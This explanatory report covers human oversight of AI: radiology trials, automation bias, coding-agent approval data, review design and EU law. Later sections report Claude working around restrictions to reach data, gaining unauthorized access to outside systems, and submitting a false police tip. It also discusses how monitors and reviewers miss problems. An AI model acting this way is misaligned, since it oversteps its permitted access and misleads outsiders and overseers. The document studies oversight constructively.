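MASAI's results are compatible with those of the experiments with wrong advice, because MASAI measured the overall result and the experiments measured what happens when the AI fails. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 71 of 100 cancers, and with AI finds 90% of the cancers it marks but only 39% of those it misses. The 90% is an assumption, and the other two rates come from the 2026 mammography experiment. If the AI misses ten of the 100 cancers, the radiologist still finds 85 in all, 14 more than when working alone. The radiologist would do better alone only if the AI missed more than 37.

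MASAI's result may have been good partly because its AI was right much more often than the ones in the experiments. No study has varied the other features of the Swedish program one at a time, so how much each contributed is uncertain.

Under the program's fixed roles, the AI determined how many people would read a mammogram, and radiologists interpreted it. This prevented a tired or hurried team from choosing which second readings to skip. Hiding the AI's marks until the end probably mattered less, because forming a view first helped little in the heart-sound trial. The Swedish radiologists also saw the risk score before they looked at the images, so their first impressions weren't fully independent.

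The designers deliberately showed radiologists the score so that they would expect more cancer in high-risk mammograms and miss less of it, and expect less in the others and raise fewer false alarms. This counteracts the low-prevalence effect in the mammograms most likely to show cancer. But when a mammogram with cancer gets a low score, only one radiologist reads it, and the score has led that radiologist not to expect cancer.

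A better version of the AI doesn't necessarily solve that problem. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the old version. The upgrade helped with cancers that radiologists were already finding, but not with those they had missed. A program that dropped more human readings because of the improvement on the first group could be removing checks for cancers that the AI had not become better at flagging.

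Expertise only partly protects people from wrong advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings cut the share of normal scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%. The share stayed at 63% for very experienced readers, though the study had only nine readers. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many AI errors as inexperienced ones but still missed over half. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that hospitals give AI mainly to trainees, who gained the most from it in Norway, but less experienced doctors may also be the most easily misled when it is wrong.

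Cutting readings makes expertise harder to maintain. If a program keeps all its radiologists, someone who used to read 5,000 mammograms a year will read about 2,800. If it employs fewer, each one reads enough to maintain their skill, but there are fewer people to bring back double reading when the AI fails. During MASAI, the software failed on 342 mammograms, and radiologists could give those the standard two readings because the program still had enough readers.

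Hospitals will find the MASAI trial's measurement of outcomes harder to copy than its other features. Many Swedish regions have already begun using AI in screening, and the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, told Lund University that getting started mainly means adding the software to existing IT systems. Checking that it continues to work takes much more effort. At the rate in MASAI's control group, a program that screens 10,000 women a year would have about 18 interval cancers among them. A 20% increase would add three or four, which is less than the typical variation from one year to the next. Regions would have to pool their figures to notice an increase of that size, and they would still learn of it about two years after the readings.

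## Coding agents and approval of AI actions

A radiologist using AI checks advice about one image at a time, whereas a coding agent takes many actions in a row, such as editing files, running commands and sending a change to colleagues. Any of these actions can do damage before a person sees the result, so the supervisor has to decide when to look as well as what to look for. Agents also log their actions, so their makers can study supervision across millions of cases instead of a few dozen drivers or doctors.

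A programmer who asks an agent to fix a broken export button can supervise the agent in several ways, and most people combine them.

| Method | What the programmer does | What it can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Answers a request before the agent edits a file or runs a command | Any error the programmer recognizes | Constant requests wear down attention |
| Approving everything in advance | Lets the agent act without asking | Nothing by itself | Depends entirely on other checks |
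| Interrupting | Watches the agent and stops it midway | Errors that are still in progress | Somebody has to be watching |
| Reviewing the finished work | Reads the final change and the test results | Errors in the code | Comes too late for a deleted file or a sent email |

A programmer who approves each action could stop a coding agent from deleting a folder of customer records while tidying up. An interruption would probably come too late, and the finished code might show no sign of the deletion.

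### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code. It also sampled 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. In the table, a *turn* lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, has a question or is interrupted.

| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything in advance | About 20% for users with under 50 sessions | Over 40% for users with 750 sessions |
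| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% for users with about 10 sessions | About 9% for more experienced users |
| Length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds | Under 25 minutes in late September 2025 | Over 45 minutes in early January 2026 |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 in August 2025 | 3.3 in December 2025 |

The typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds, so the growth in length concerns a few very long jobs.

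Staff interventions fell by 39% while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, which could explain the whole fall. If success rose from 30% to 60%, for example, failures would fall by 43%, from 70% to 40%. Staff may therefore have corrected about the same share of mistakes as before. The comparison is loose because the interventions cover all kinds of tasks, but staff who intervene less when less goes wrong aren't necessarily checking less.

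Later figures from the company are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the rate at which staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude fell steadily for a year. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. But an AI judge counted a session as successful if Claude clearly succeeded without needing corrections, so a session may count as a success because the programmer overlooked a mistake and didn't correct it. A better test would use evidence that doesn't depend on the programmer's attention, such as bugs that appear weeks later.

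### Experience or better models?

Claude's longest turns grew smoothly in length across model releases. If people gave Claude more freedom only because the models improved, the length should have jumped at each release. Anthropic suggests that regular users were coming to trust the tool and trying more ambitious tasks, and that the product around the model was improving too.

The smooth rise makes it unlikely that model quality was the only cause, but doesn't show how much each cause contributed. Users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would spread the effect of a release over time. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Two likely reasons are that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and that people returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work. This measure can therefore change even if no individual user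 changes how they supervise.

The rise in advance approval looks like a more direct effect of experience, because the chart compares users by number of sessions. But it covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Those who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day, and these heavy users may have disliked approving actions from the start. Users also had their later sessions with newer models, so experience and model quality increased together. And Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, so some users may just have taken a while to change the setting.

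To separate the effect of a better model from that of experience, researchers could compare approval rates between newcomers who started just before a release and newcomers who started just after it, at the same number of sessions. A difference between the groups would suggest that the model affects approval, and a rise within each group while the model stayed the same would suggest that experience does.

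The harm from reduced checking depends on why people relax. When they relax because a model makes fewer errors, the improvement at least offsets some of the lost checking. When they relax through familiarity, as drivers in the Volvo trial seem to have done within a month, the model hasn't improved, so more errors can get through.

### Less oversight or a different kind?

Anthropic argues that experienced users still supervise Claude, but in a different way. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong, which would explain why advance approval and interruptions both rise with experience.

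Interruptions may have risen partly because programmers who approve all actions in advance can't stop a bad one by refusing permission, so they have to interrupt. *The human in the loop illusion*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article, puts the approval rate for agents' permission requests at 93%. At that rate, someone who answers three requests per turn would refuse at least one in about 20% of turns. Moving a fifth of all sessions to advance approval would then remove refusals from about 4% of turns, roughly offsetting the extra interruptions. With more than three requests per turn, experienced users would be stepping in less often overall.

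The number of interruptions also doesn't show how many errors users caught. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users provided missing technical context or corrections in 32%, and 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Calculating the share of errors users caught would require knowing how many Claude made.

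A change in supervision matters less when people can undo an agent's mistakes. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the sampled actions by customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. For most of the others, a later check could prevent lasting harm. Software also suits this kind of supervision because people can test and compare code before releasing it. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift could be slower or different in fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it.

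Humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because the AI that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The lower figure doesn't prove carelessness, since approving every step becomes impractical when a task has thousands of them, and complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users. But people still see a smaller share of the steps in the work that is hardest to reconstruct afterwards.

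Claude makes up for some of this by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it requested clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps when Claude recognizes that it is unsure, but like the flags discussed earlier, it doesn't protect against mistakes Claude makes confidently.

Anthropic concludes that models could handle more independence than people currently give them. It compares the longest turns with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But METR's test had no real-world consequences. An agent that fails half the time may be well worth using, but someone still has to find out which tasks failed.

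The company also advises regulators not to require human approval of every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells the agent and benefits from less friction, but its advice has some merit, since requiring approval does little good if people approve actions without reading them.

### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop paying close attention to requests after approving many of them. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi discuss it in the 2026 position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which argues that "oversight degrades the overseer".

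The paper's argument starts from the programmer's two roles, which are to finish a job and to check the work of the agent doing it. Checking means following the agent's plan, choice of tools and stated reasoning, which appear faster than anyone can read them, so people skim and approve. As they do less of the work themselves, they lose the knowledge they would need to spot a mistake. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop in which AI developers treat hasty approvals as signs of success and train new models on them. Those models could learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, which would weaken oversight further.

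A better model could make approval fatigue worse. Suppose a programmer answers 100 requests a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, so a dangerous request arrives about every two working weeks. If a new model makes dangerous requests five times rarer but the total number of requests stays the same, the programmer approves harmless requests for about ten weeks between dangerous ones. The low-prevalence effect suggests that the programmer would then approve a larger share of the dangerous requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so exposure to approval requests is already high.

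The paper contains no new data, and the evidence behind its claims varies a great deal:

- **Shortcuts.** The best evidence about coding agents comes from the research on experienced developers' shortcuts mentioned at the start. It also found that developers became distant from the code they had to review.
- **Approval fatigue.** The paper cites a post by Anthropic, a working paper, an anonymous online encyclopedia and a 2013 study of people supervising unmanned vehicles. The idea is plausible, but this is thin support for how quickly programmers' attention declines.
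- **Lost skills.** Some of the evidence comes from other fields, including the Polish colonoscopy study, whose results could have other causes. The paper also cites reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI, which it calls initial evidence, and personal accounts of boring review work.
- **The feedback loop.** Research shows that people prefer and trust AI models that agree with them. No cited study follows the whole loop from tired reviewers to a model that is harder to oversee, and the paper itself labels the loop "potential".

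A 93% approval rate doesn't show that people are fatigued, because a perfectly attentive person would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. To detect fatigue, researchers would have to measure what share of harmful requests people approve and whether that share grows during a long session.

The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. It answers that a search engine only returns results for someone to judge, whereas an agent acts. It also argues that models change too fast for people to adjust, and cites research in which improving models' reasoning made them more likely to invent tools or misuse real ones. If so, users could become good at spotting one model's mistakes just as a new model begins to make different ones. Anthropic's interruption figures give the objection some support, since experienced users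 do seem to develop a way of supervising, but the figures don't show that it works.

Another objection is that better-aligned models will make human oversight unnecessary. The paper replies that nobody has demonstrated the advances this would require, and that training on users' approval won't produce them if users approve carelessly. This is a good answer to the claim that oversight will soon be obsolete, but a weaker argument against modestly reducing checks, which can be reasonable long before a model is perfect.

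### More work to check

Better agents can also give people more work to check. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI wrote 25% of the company's new code in October 2024, 50% by fall 2025 and later 75%. Google says human developers review this code, so their formal responsibility for checking AI has grown with its share of the code.

These percentages don't measure how much time people spend on review or how carefully they read. People can also review more changes even while the share they review falls. For example, if the number of changes doubled and the share that people reviewed fell from 100% to 75%, they would still review 50% more changes.

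Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. It also says the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as quickly as Claude writes it.

Many of Anthropic's staff consider Claude's code about as good as human code. If the error rate is unchanged and volume is eight times higher, the break-even formula implies that reviewers who used to catch 80% of errors would have to catch 97.5% to keep escaped errors level. Lines of code overstate useful output, as Anthropic says, and a change eight times as long isn't necessarily eight times as risky. But keeping the same number of reviewers, or even the same catch rate, would not be enough to prevent an increase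 in escaped errors.

Anthropic has added an automated Claude reviewer that reads proposed changes before they can merge. In a test on past incidents affecting claude.ai, the company found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. Those bugs had got past the existing checks, so the reviewer does improve on them. In the example above, however, stopping a third of the remaining errors would still leave more than five times as many as before the volume grew. The reviewer may also miss some of the same kinds of errors as the Claude model that wrote the code.

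Checking after the fact has grown even more. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The scan missed a set of transcripts with internet access, and the company didn't find the fourth case, which dated from January, until August.

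The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious or worse. A person reading one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read all 9.2 million. Software made this amount of checking possible, but the review took place after the break-ins.

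In these examples, oversight grows alongside capability, mainly because there is more AI work to check. They don't show that people spend more hours checking, or that each hour of checking has become more valuable. A better model could still reduce the need for oversight of any single code change, even while total checking rises.

### The false police tip

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model indicated in a form that it might have information about a case listed on the site. The tip was marked as spam and never reached police, who later found it in the site's records.

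CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on October 7. That was 81 days after the tip. Much of the delay was in detecting the incident rather than reporting it. Anthropic discovered it only after more than two months, according to Ava Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

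The public explanations focus on the model's behavior and don't attribute the incidents to reduced vigilance. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups incidents by what Claude did, including submitting a sensitive form when it should not have and working around restrictions to reach data. The company attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task, and said it was changing Claude's training. Persistence doesn't explain the police tip well, because Fortune mentions no restriction that the model had to get around. A model told to perform tasks on random web pages could submit a false form while doing roughly what it was asked.

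The case also doesn't fit the pattern of a better model making its supervisors less vigilant. Anthropic had several stronger models than Haiku 4.5 by July 2026, and Fortune's account doesn't describe anyone who had stopped watching such tests. Checking may have been inadequate from the beginning rather than declining over time. In Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, by contrast, staff gave a more trusted model greater access and interacted with it less often.

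The tip shows the weakness of relying on review after the fact. Nobody stopped the form before it went out, and the spam marking prevented a problem before Anthropic had noticed it. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after this and similar cases. Such a restriction protects outsiders even when nobody is watching, but tests without the live web may reveal less about how a model will behave there.

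## Ways to cut or keep human checking safely

Most work with AI can't be isolated from the outside world, so its safety depends partly on keeping human checks effective or knowing which ones can be safely removed. The right fix depends on why the checking weakened. A reviewer who rarely sees an error may need to be given more errors to find, while a manager who counts only the errors that reviewers catch also needs an estimate of the errors they miss.

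### Planted errors

Airports try to keep baggage screeners alert with *threat image projection*, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. The US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing the method in 2000 and hoped it would make screeners more diligent, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). Real threats are too rare for screeners to learn from them how well they are doing, so the inserted images let them see threats more often and get feedback.

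In the earlier signal-detection example, the reviewer caught a smaller share of errors after the error rate fell from 10% to 2%. Planting about 890 errors among 10,000 outputs could reverse that decline by bringing the error rate back to 10%. A reviewer who couldn't tell planted errors from real ones would then miss 108 of the 200 real errors instead of 166, but would also wrongly reject 176 correct outputs instead of 16. Even before counting the work of planting and removing errors, this is worthwhile only if a missed error does nearly three times as much harm as a false alarm.

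*Examining Threat Image Projection Artifacts and Related Issues* (2018) credits the method with raising screeners' attention and motivation. That doesn't show that they find more real bombs, which are too rare for an airport to count. The method is more clearly useful for measuring performance. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) reports a study of checkpoint screeners with a high workload, in which the share of planted items they found fell by 2% after ten minutes and then fell faster. An airport could use such figures to decide how often screeners should take a break.

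Planted images must look real, or screeners can learn to spot the fakes instead of the weapons. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that some planted images look artificial. Judging individual screeners also takes a lot of data, because a screener who finds 16 of 20 planted items could have a true detection rate from about 58% to 92%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling results and using a large, representative library of images.

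*EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI's assessments of teaching videos and had experts check them. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They mostly kept their own ratings, revising 17% when the AI was right and 21% when it was wrong.

The kinds of errors planted affect the result. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A company that planted only wrong numbers would never discover this weakness.

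Planted errors can also show how many more errors an extra check catches. Lijo gave an AI reviewer drafts that each contained one wrong figure and limited how many figures it could look up. The reviewer caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. These experiments did not test whether regular planting keeps people alert for months.

### Rewards, audits and hidden answers

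Paying reviewers for each planted error they find gives them a much stronger reason to check carefully than penalizing them for missed errors found in audits. Suppose a careful check takes effort worth $1, the model is wrong 2% of the time and an auditor re-reads 5% of outputs. Only one output in 1,000 is both wrong and audited, so the penalty for a miss would have to be $1,000 to make careful checking worthwhile. In the earlier example, a reward of $50 per planted error was enough. The employer would also have to deduct something for false alarms, because otherwise a reviewer could collect every reward by rejecting everything.

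Employers can also hide the AI's answer on a random sample of cases. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its decision before forming their own. On the hidden cases, reviewers have to reach their own decisions, and the employer can compare their accuracy with and without the AI. A hospital that always showed the AI's answer could not detect a gap like the one in the 2026 mammography experiment, where radiologists found fewer of the cancers the AI missed when they worked with it than when they worked without it.

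The sample has to be random because reviewers who chose their own unaided cases might pick easy ones. Hiding the AI's answer is probably more useful for measuring reviewers and keeping them in practice than for preventing errors in the sampled cases. In the heart-sound trial, cognitive forcing didn't improve people's final decisions.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends rotating reviewers and training them to recognize fatigue. The airport data give some support for rotation, but the support for training is mostly expert opinion. About half the studies that Cabrall and colleagues surveyed recommended training, selection or rewards for people who supervise automation, but that count doesn't show that these measures work.

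### Measuring the catch rate

To set a review budget, a manager needs to know how many errors get past review. One way to estimate this is *independent re-review*, in which a second person checks a random sample of outputs without seeing the first reviewer's verdicts. The estimated catch rate is the share of the second reviewer's confirmed errors that the first reviewer also caught. If the second reviewer finds 60 errors and the first caught 48 of them, the estimate is 80%. The estimate still holds if the second reviewer misses some errors, as long as the two don't tend to miss the same ones.

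How large must the sample be? If the true catch rate is about 80%, an estimate accurate to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence requires the second reviewer to find about

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 61 errors

If the second reviewer also catches 80% of errors, measuring the catch rate this way takes about 770 outputs from a model with a 10% error rate, but about 3,800, or five times as many, from a model with a 2% error rate. At five minutes each, reviewing the larger sample takes 320 hours. Planting 61 errors would measure the catch rate just as precisely with much less work, but only for the kinds of error planted.

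The method overestimates the catch rate when both reviewers find the same errors difficult. If both reviewers always catch the easy half of all errors, and each independently catches 60% of the rest, each reviewer's true catch rate is 80%, but the method estimates 85%. Some errors may also be nearly invisible to any human reader. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this is likely in AI-generated research, partly because training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to human judges. A third reader wouldn't solve that problem, so an organization also needs evidence from outside the review, such as the cancer registry in the MASAI trial.

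The manager can then set staffing by escaped errors instead of caught ones. If reviewers caught 160 errors in a month and the catch rate was between 70% and 90%, roughly 18 to 69 errors escaped. A manager who has promised to keep escapes below 50 shouldn't cut staff yet, even though the best estimate is 40.

The sample must include cases the AI doesn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of US food-assistance payments. When the AI missed some of the errors it was designed to detect, 17 jurisdictions met the study's target if people reviewed only the flagged cases, and 25 met it if people also did ordinary reviews of the rest. When the AI caught all the errors it was designed to detect, these numbers rose only to 21 and 27, because it still couldn't detect other types of error.

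Random human review can't by itself rule out a large number of problems when the volume is very high. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, one or two in every thousand, and that people review about 50 of the flagged ones. If people instead read 50 random transcripts a week for a year and found nothing wrong, the problem rate could still be about 0.12%, or almost 60,000 transcripts a week out of at least 50 million. The paper proposes that AI companies report the share of planted flaws that get past both their monitors and their human reviewers. This test works however rare real problems are, but it covers only the kinds of flaw that someone thought to plant.

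### Permissions that expire

Checks often erode because nobody has to decide to drop them. An organization can reverse this by making reduced review a temporary permission, so that full review returns if nobody acts. For a company that wants to read only a quarter of its model's small refunds, the permission might include these terms:

- Independent re-review must have shown fewer than 50 escaped errors a month for three months.
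- It covers refunds under $100 and no other decisions.
- It ends after six months unless someone presents new figures.
- Full review returns automatically when the model changes, until the new version has passed a test on the company's own cases.

The limit on refunds keeps the company from using evidence about minor decisions to justify riskier ones. The company could also tie the model's independence to the measured catch rate, much as Euro NCAP capped a car's credit for assistance at its driver-engagement score.

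After an update, the company can return to full review for a short period. If reviewers find no errors in 300 outputs, the new version's error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. But a version with a 0.5% error rate would pass this check only 22% of the time, so the company may want a larger sample that allows for a few errors. If updates arrive every few weeks, it might use planted errors and a smaller sample for minor updates, at the risk of misjudging which updates are minor.

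An organization can return to full human review only if its people still know how to do it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organization that decides how much to spend on keeping its reviewers skilled. With the best automated checker, the organization detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works. But it stops paying for routine practice, so it detects only 21.5% of errors when the checker first fails. With the least informative checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. The organization foresees the loss of skill and accepts it because practice is expensive.

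Training that starts after a failure comes too late for the first cases. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, new training takes four periods to have an effect and people lose 10% of their skill in each period, so the organization must begin with 37% more skill than it needs. In an emergency, reviewers can also accept more false alarms. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases worst-case detection from 21.5% to 50.6%.

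In some industries, workers lose permission to do a job if they don't practice it enough. A US nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. An airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. A company could similarly require its backup reviewers to complete a certain number of cases without seeing the AI's answer.

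The evidence for these measures varies:

| Measure | Response it addresses | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Attention and effort | Airport use, and experiments that measured catch rates but not lasting alertness |
| Pay for accuracy | Effort | Experiments with mixed results |
| Hidden answers on a random sample | Attention and effort | Indirect: experiments in which wrong AI answers misled people |
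| Selective automation | Effort | A fact-checking experiment with a policy that beat both full review and the AI alone |
| Independent re-review | Budgets | Statistical argument |
| Written conditions, expiry dates and return after updates | Erosion | Argument, and similar practice rules in aviation and nuclear power |
| A controlled trial before cutting staff | Budgets | MASAI, for one screening program |

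### One pilot at the controls

Aviation regulators have tested a proposed staffing cut before deciding whether to allow it. Large airliners in Europe need at least two pilots. Aircraft makers proposed letting one pilot sleep during the cruise on long flights while the other flew alone with more help from automation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as having two pilots on duty throughout.

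In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) listed situations that two pilots handle now, from a routine handover to an engine failure, and worked out what would change with only one. They drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. A pilot could start flying alone only if the autopilot was on, there was no serious fault and nobody expected trouble from weather or air traffic. If those conditions stopped holding, the sleeping pilot had to return.

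In one simulator experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Earlier research suggests that a pilot may be impaired for up to 35 minutes after waking. In another experiment, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. The researchers found no equipment that could detect a pilot's incapacitation as well as a colleague in the next seat can.

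More reassuringly, crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a stretch with one pilot flying alone, although the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. The manufacturers also hadn't given details of the new systems meant to replace the second pilot, so the researchers couldn't judge how well those systems would work.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", though they did not show that flying with one pilot is more dangerous. EASA did not need such proof to keep the two-pilot rule. According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025), the agency wants more research and new technology before it recommends going further. EASA says any new cockpit technology must first be shown to improve safety in normal flights with two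 pilots. For AI, that would mean running a better model under the existing checks before removing any of them.

Whoever proposes less oversight should therefore have to show that outcomes will be no worse. Otherwise, the organization that saves money from the cut has too little reason to look for harm afterwards. MASAI followed this principle by setting a limit in advance on extra interval cancers.

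The proof can require a lot of data. Suppose 40 errors escape per 10,000 outputs and a company wants to rule out a 20% increase. To have an 80% chance of ruling it out if the cut makes no difference, a randomized comparison needs about 470 escaped errors in each group, or roughly 236,000 outputs in all. At 10,000 outputs a month, this would take about two years, even if someone eventually found every escaped error. Ruling out a doubling would take less than two months. A company might reasonably accept the looser test for draft emails, where people can correct mistakes easily, but not for medical decisions.

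### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act legally requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and public services. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness alone may achieve little, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent the bias.

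Article 26, also on the European Commission's site, requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor how the systems perform. If they have reason to think a system presents a risk under the Act, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The regulation also weakened a more general duty on training. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI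 well enough, but now they must take measures to support that understanding.

A company can't avoid the high-risk rules by putting a person in the process. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system counts as high-risk.

The Act doesn't set a minimum catch rate or, as Gan and Gan point out, specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work. An inspector can easily confirm that a company has named and trained an overseer, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance tests can't easily show whether oversight is effective. Planted errors and independent re-review could provide evidence of effectiveness, although the Act doesn't require either by name.

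### The case against mandatory human review

Requiring a person to approve every output can take a lot of time and prevent little harm. Reviewing 10,000 outputs at five minutes each takes about 833 hours. If the model is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, they spend about five hours for each error they catch. That rises to about 52 hours if the model is wrong 0.2% of the time. Staff in a hospital or benefits office might do more good by spending those hours on other work.

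Review can also make decisions worse, because people change right answers as well as wrong ones. If reviewers correct a share *d* of the model's errors and spoil a share *f* of its correct outputs, review reduces the total number of errors only when the model's error rate is above

*f* / (*d* + *f*)

Reviewers who correct 80% of errors and spoil 1% of correct outputs reduce the total number of errors only if the AI's error rate is above about 1.2%. The inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment corrected about 20% of the AI's errors and rejected about 20% of its correct answers, so they would have improved only an AI that was wrong more than about half the time. This calculation counts all errors equally, so review can still be worthwhile at lower error rates if the errors it prevents do much more damage than the ones it adds.

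A required reviewer can also be blamed for failures they had little chance of preventing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that users now bear almost all the responsibility for overseeing agents, while the tools they need to do it well are "virtually absent". After an accident, the company can cite the reviewer's approval, even if the reviewer had only a few seconds for each decision. Giving reviewers more time and the authority to stop the system would make the responsibility fairer but also remove much of the saving from automation.

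These objections are strongest against a rule that a person must approve everything, which the AI Act mostly avoids. Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks and autonomy. It is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That requirement doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum uses if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. For other high-risk systems, an organization may be able to use random checks and the power to stop the system instead of having a person approve everything, if it can show that this oversight is effective.
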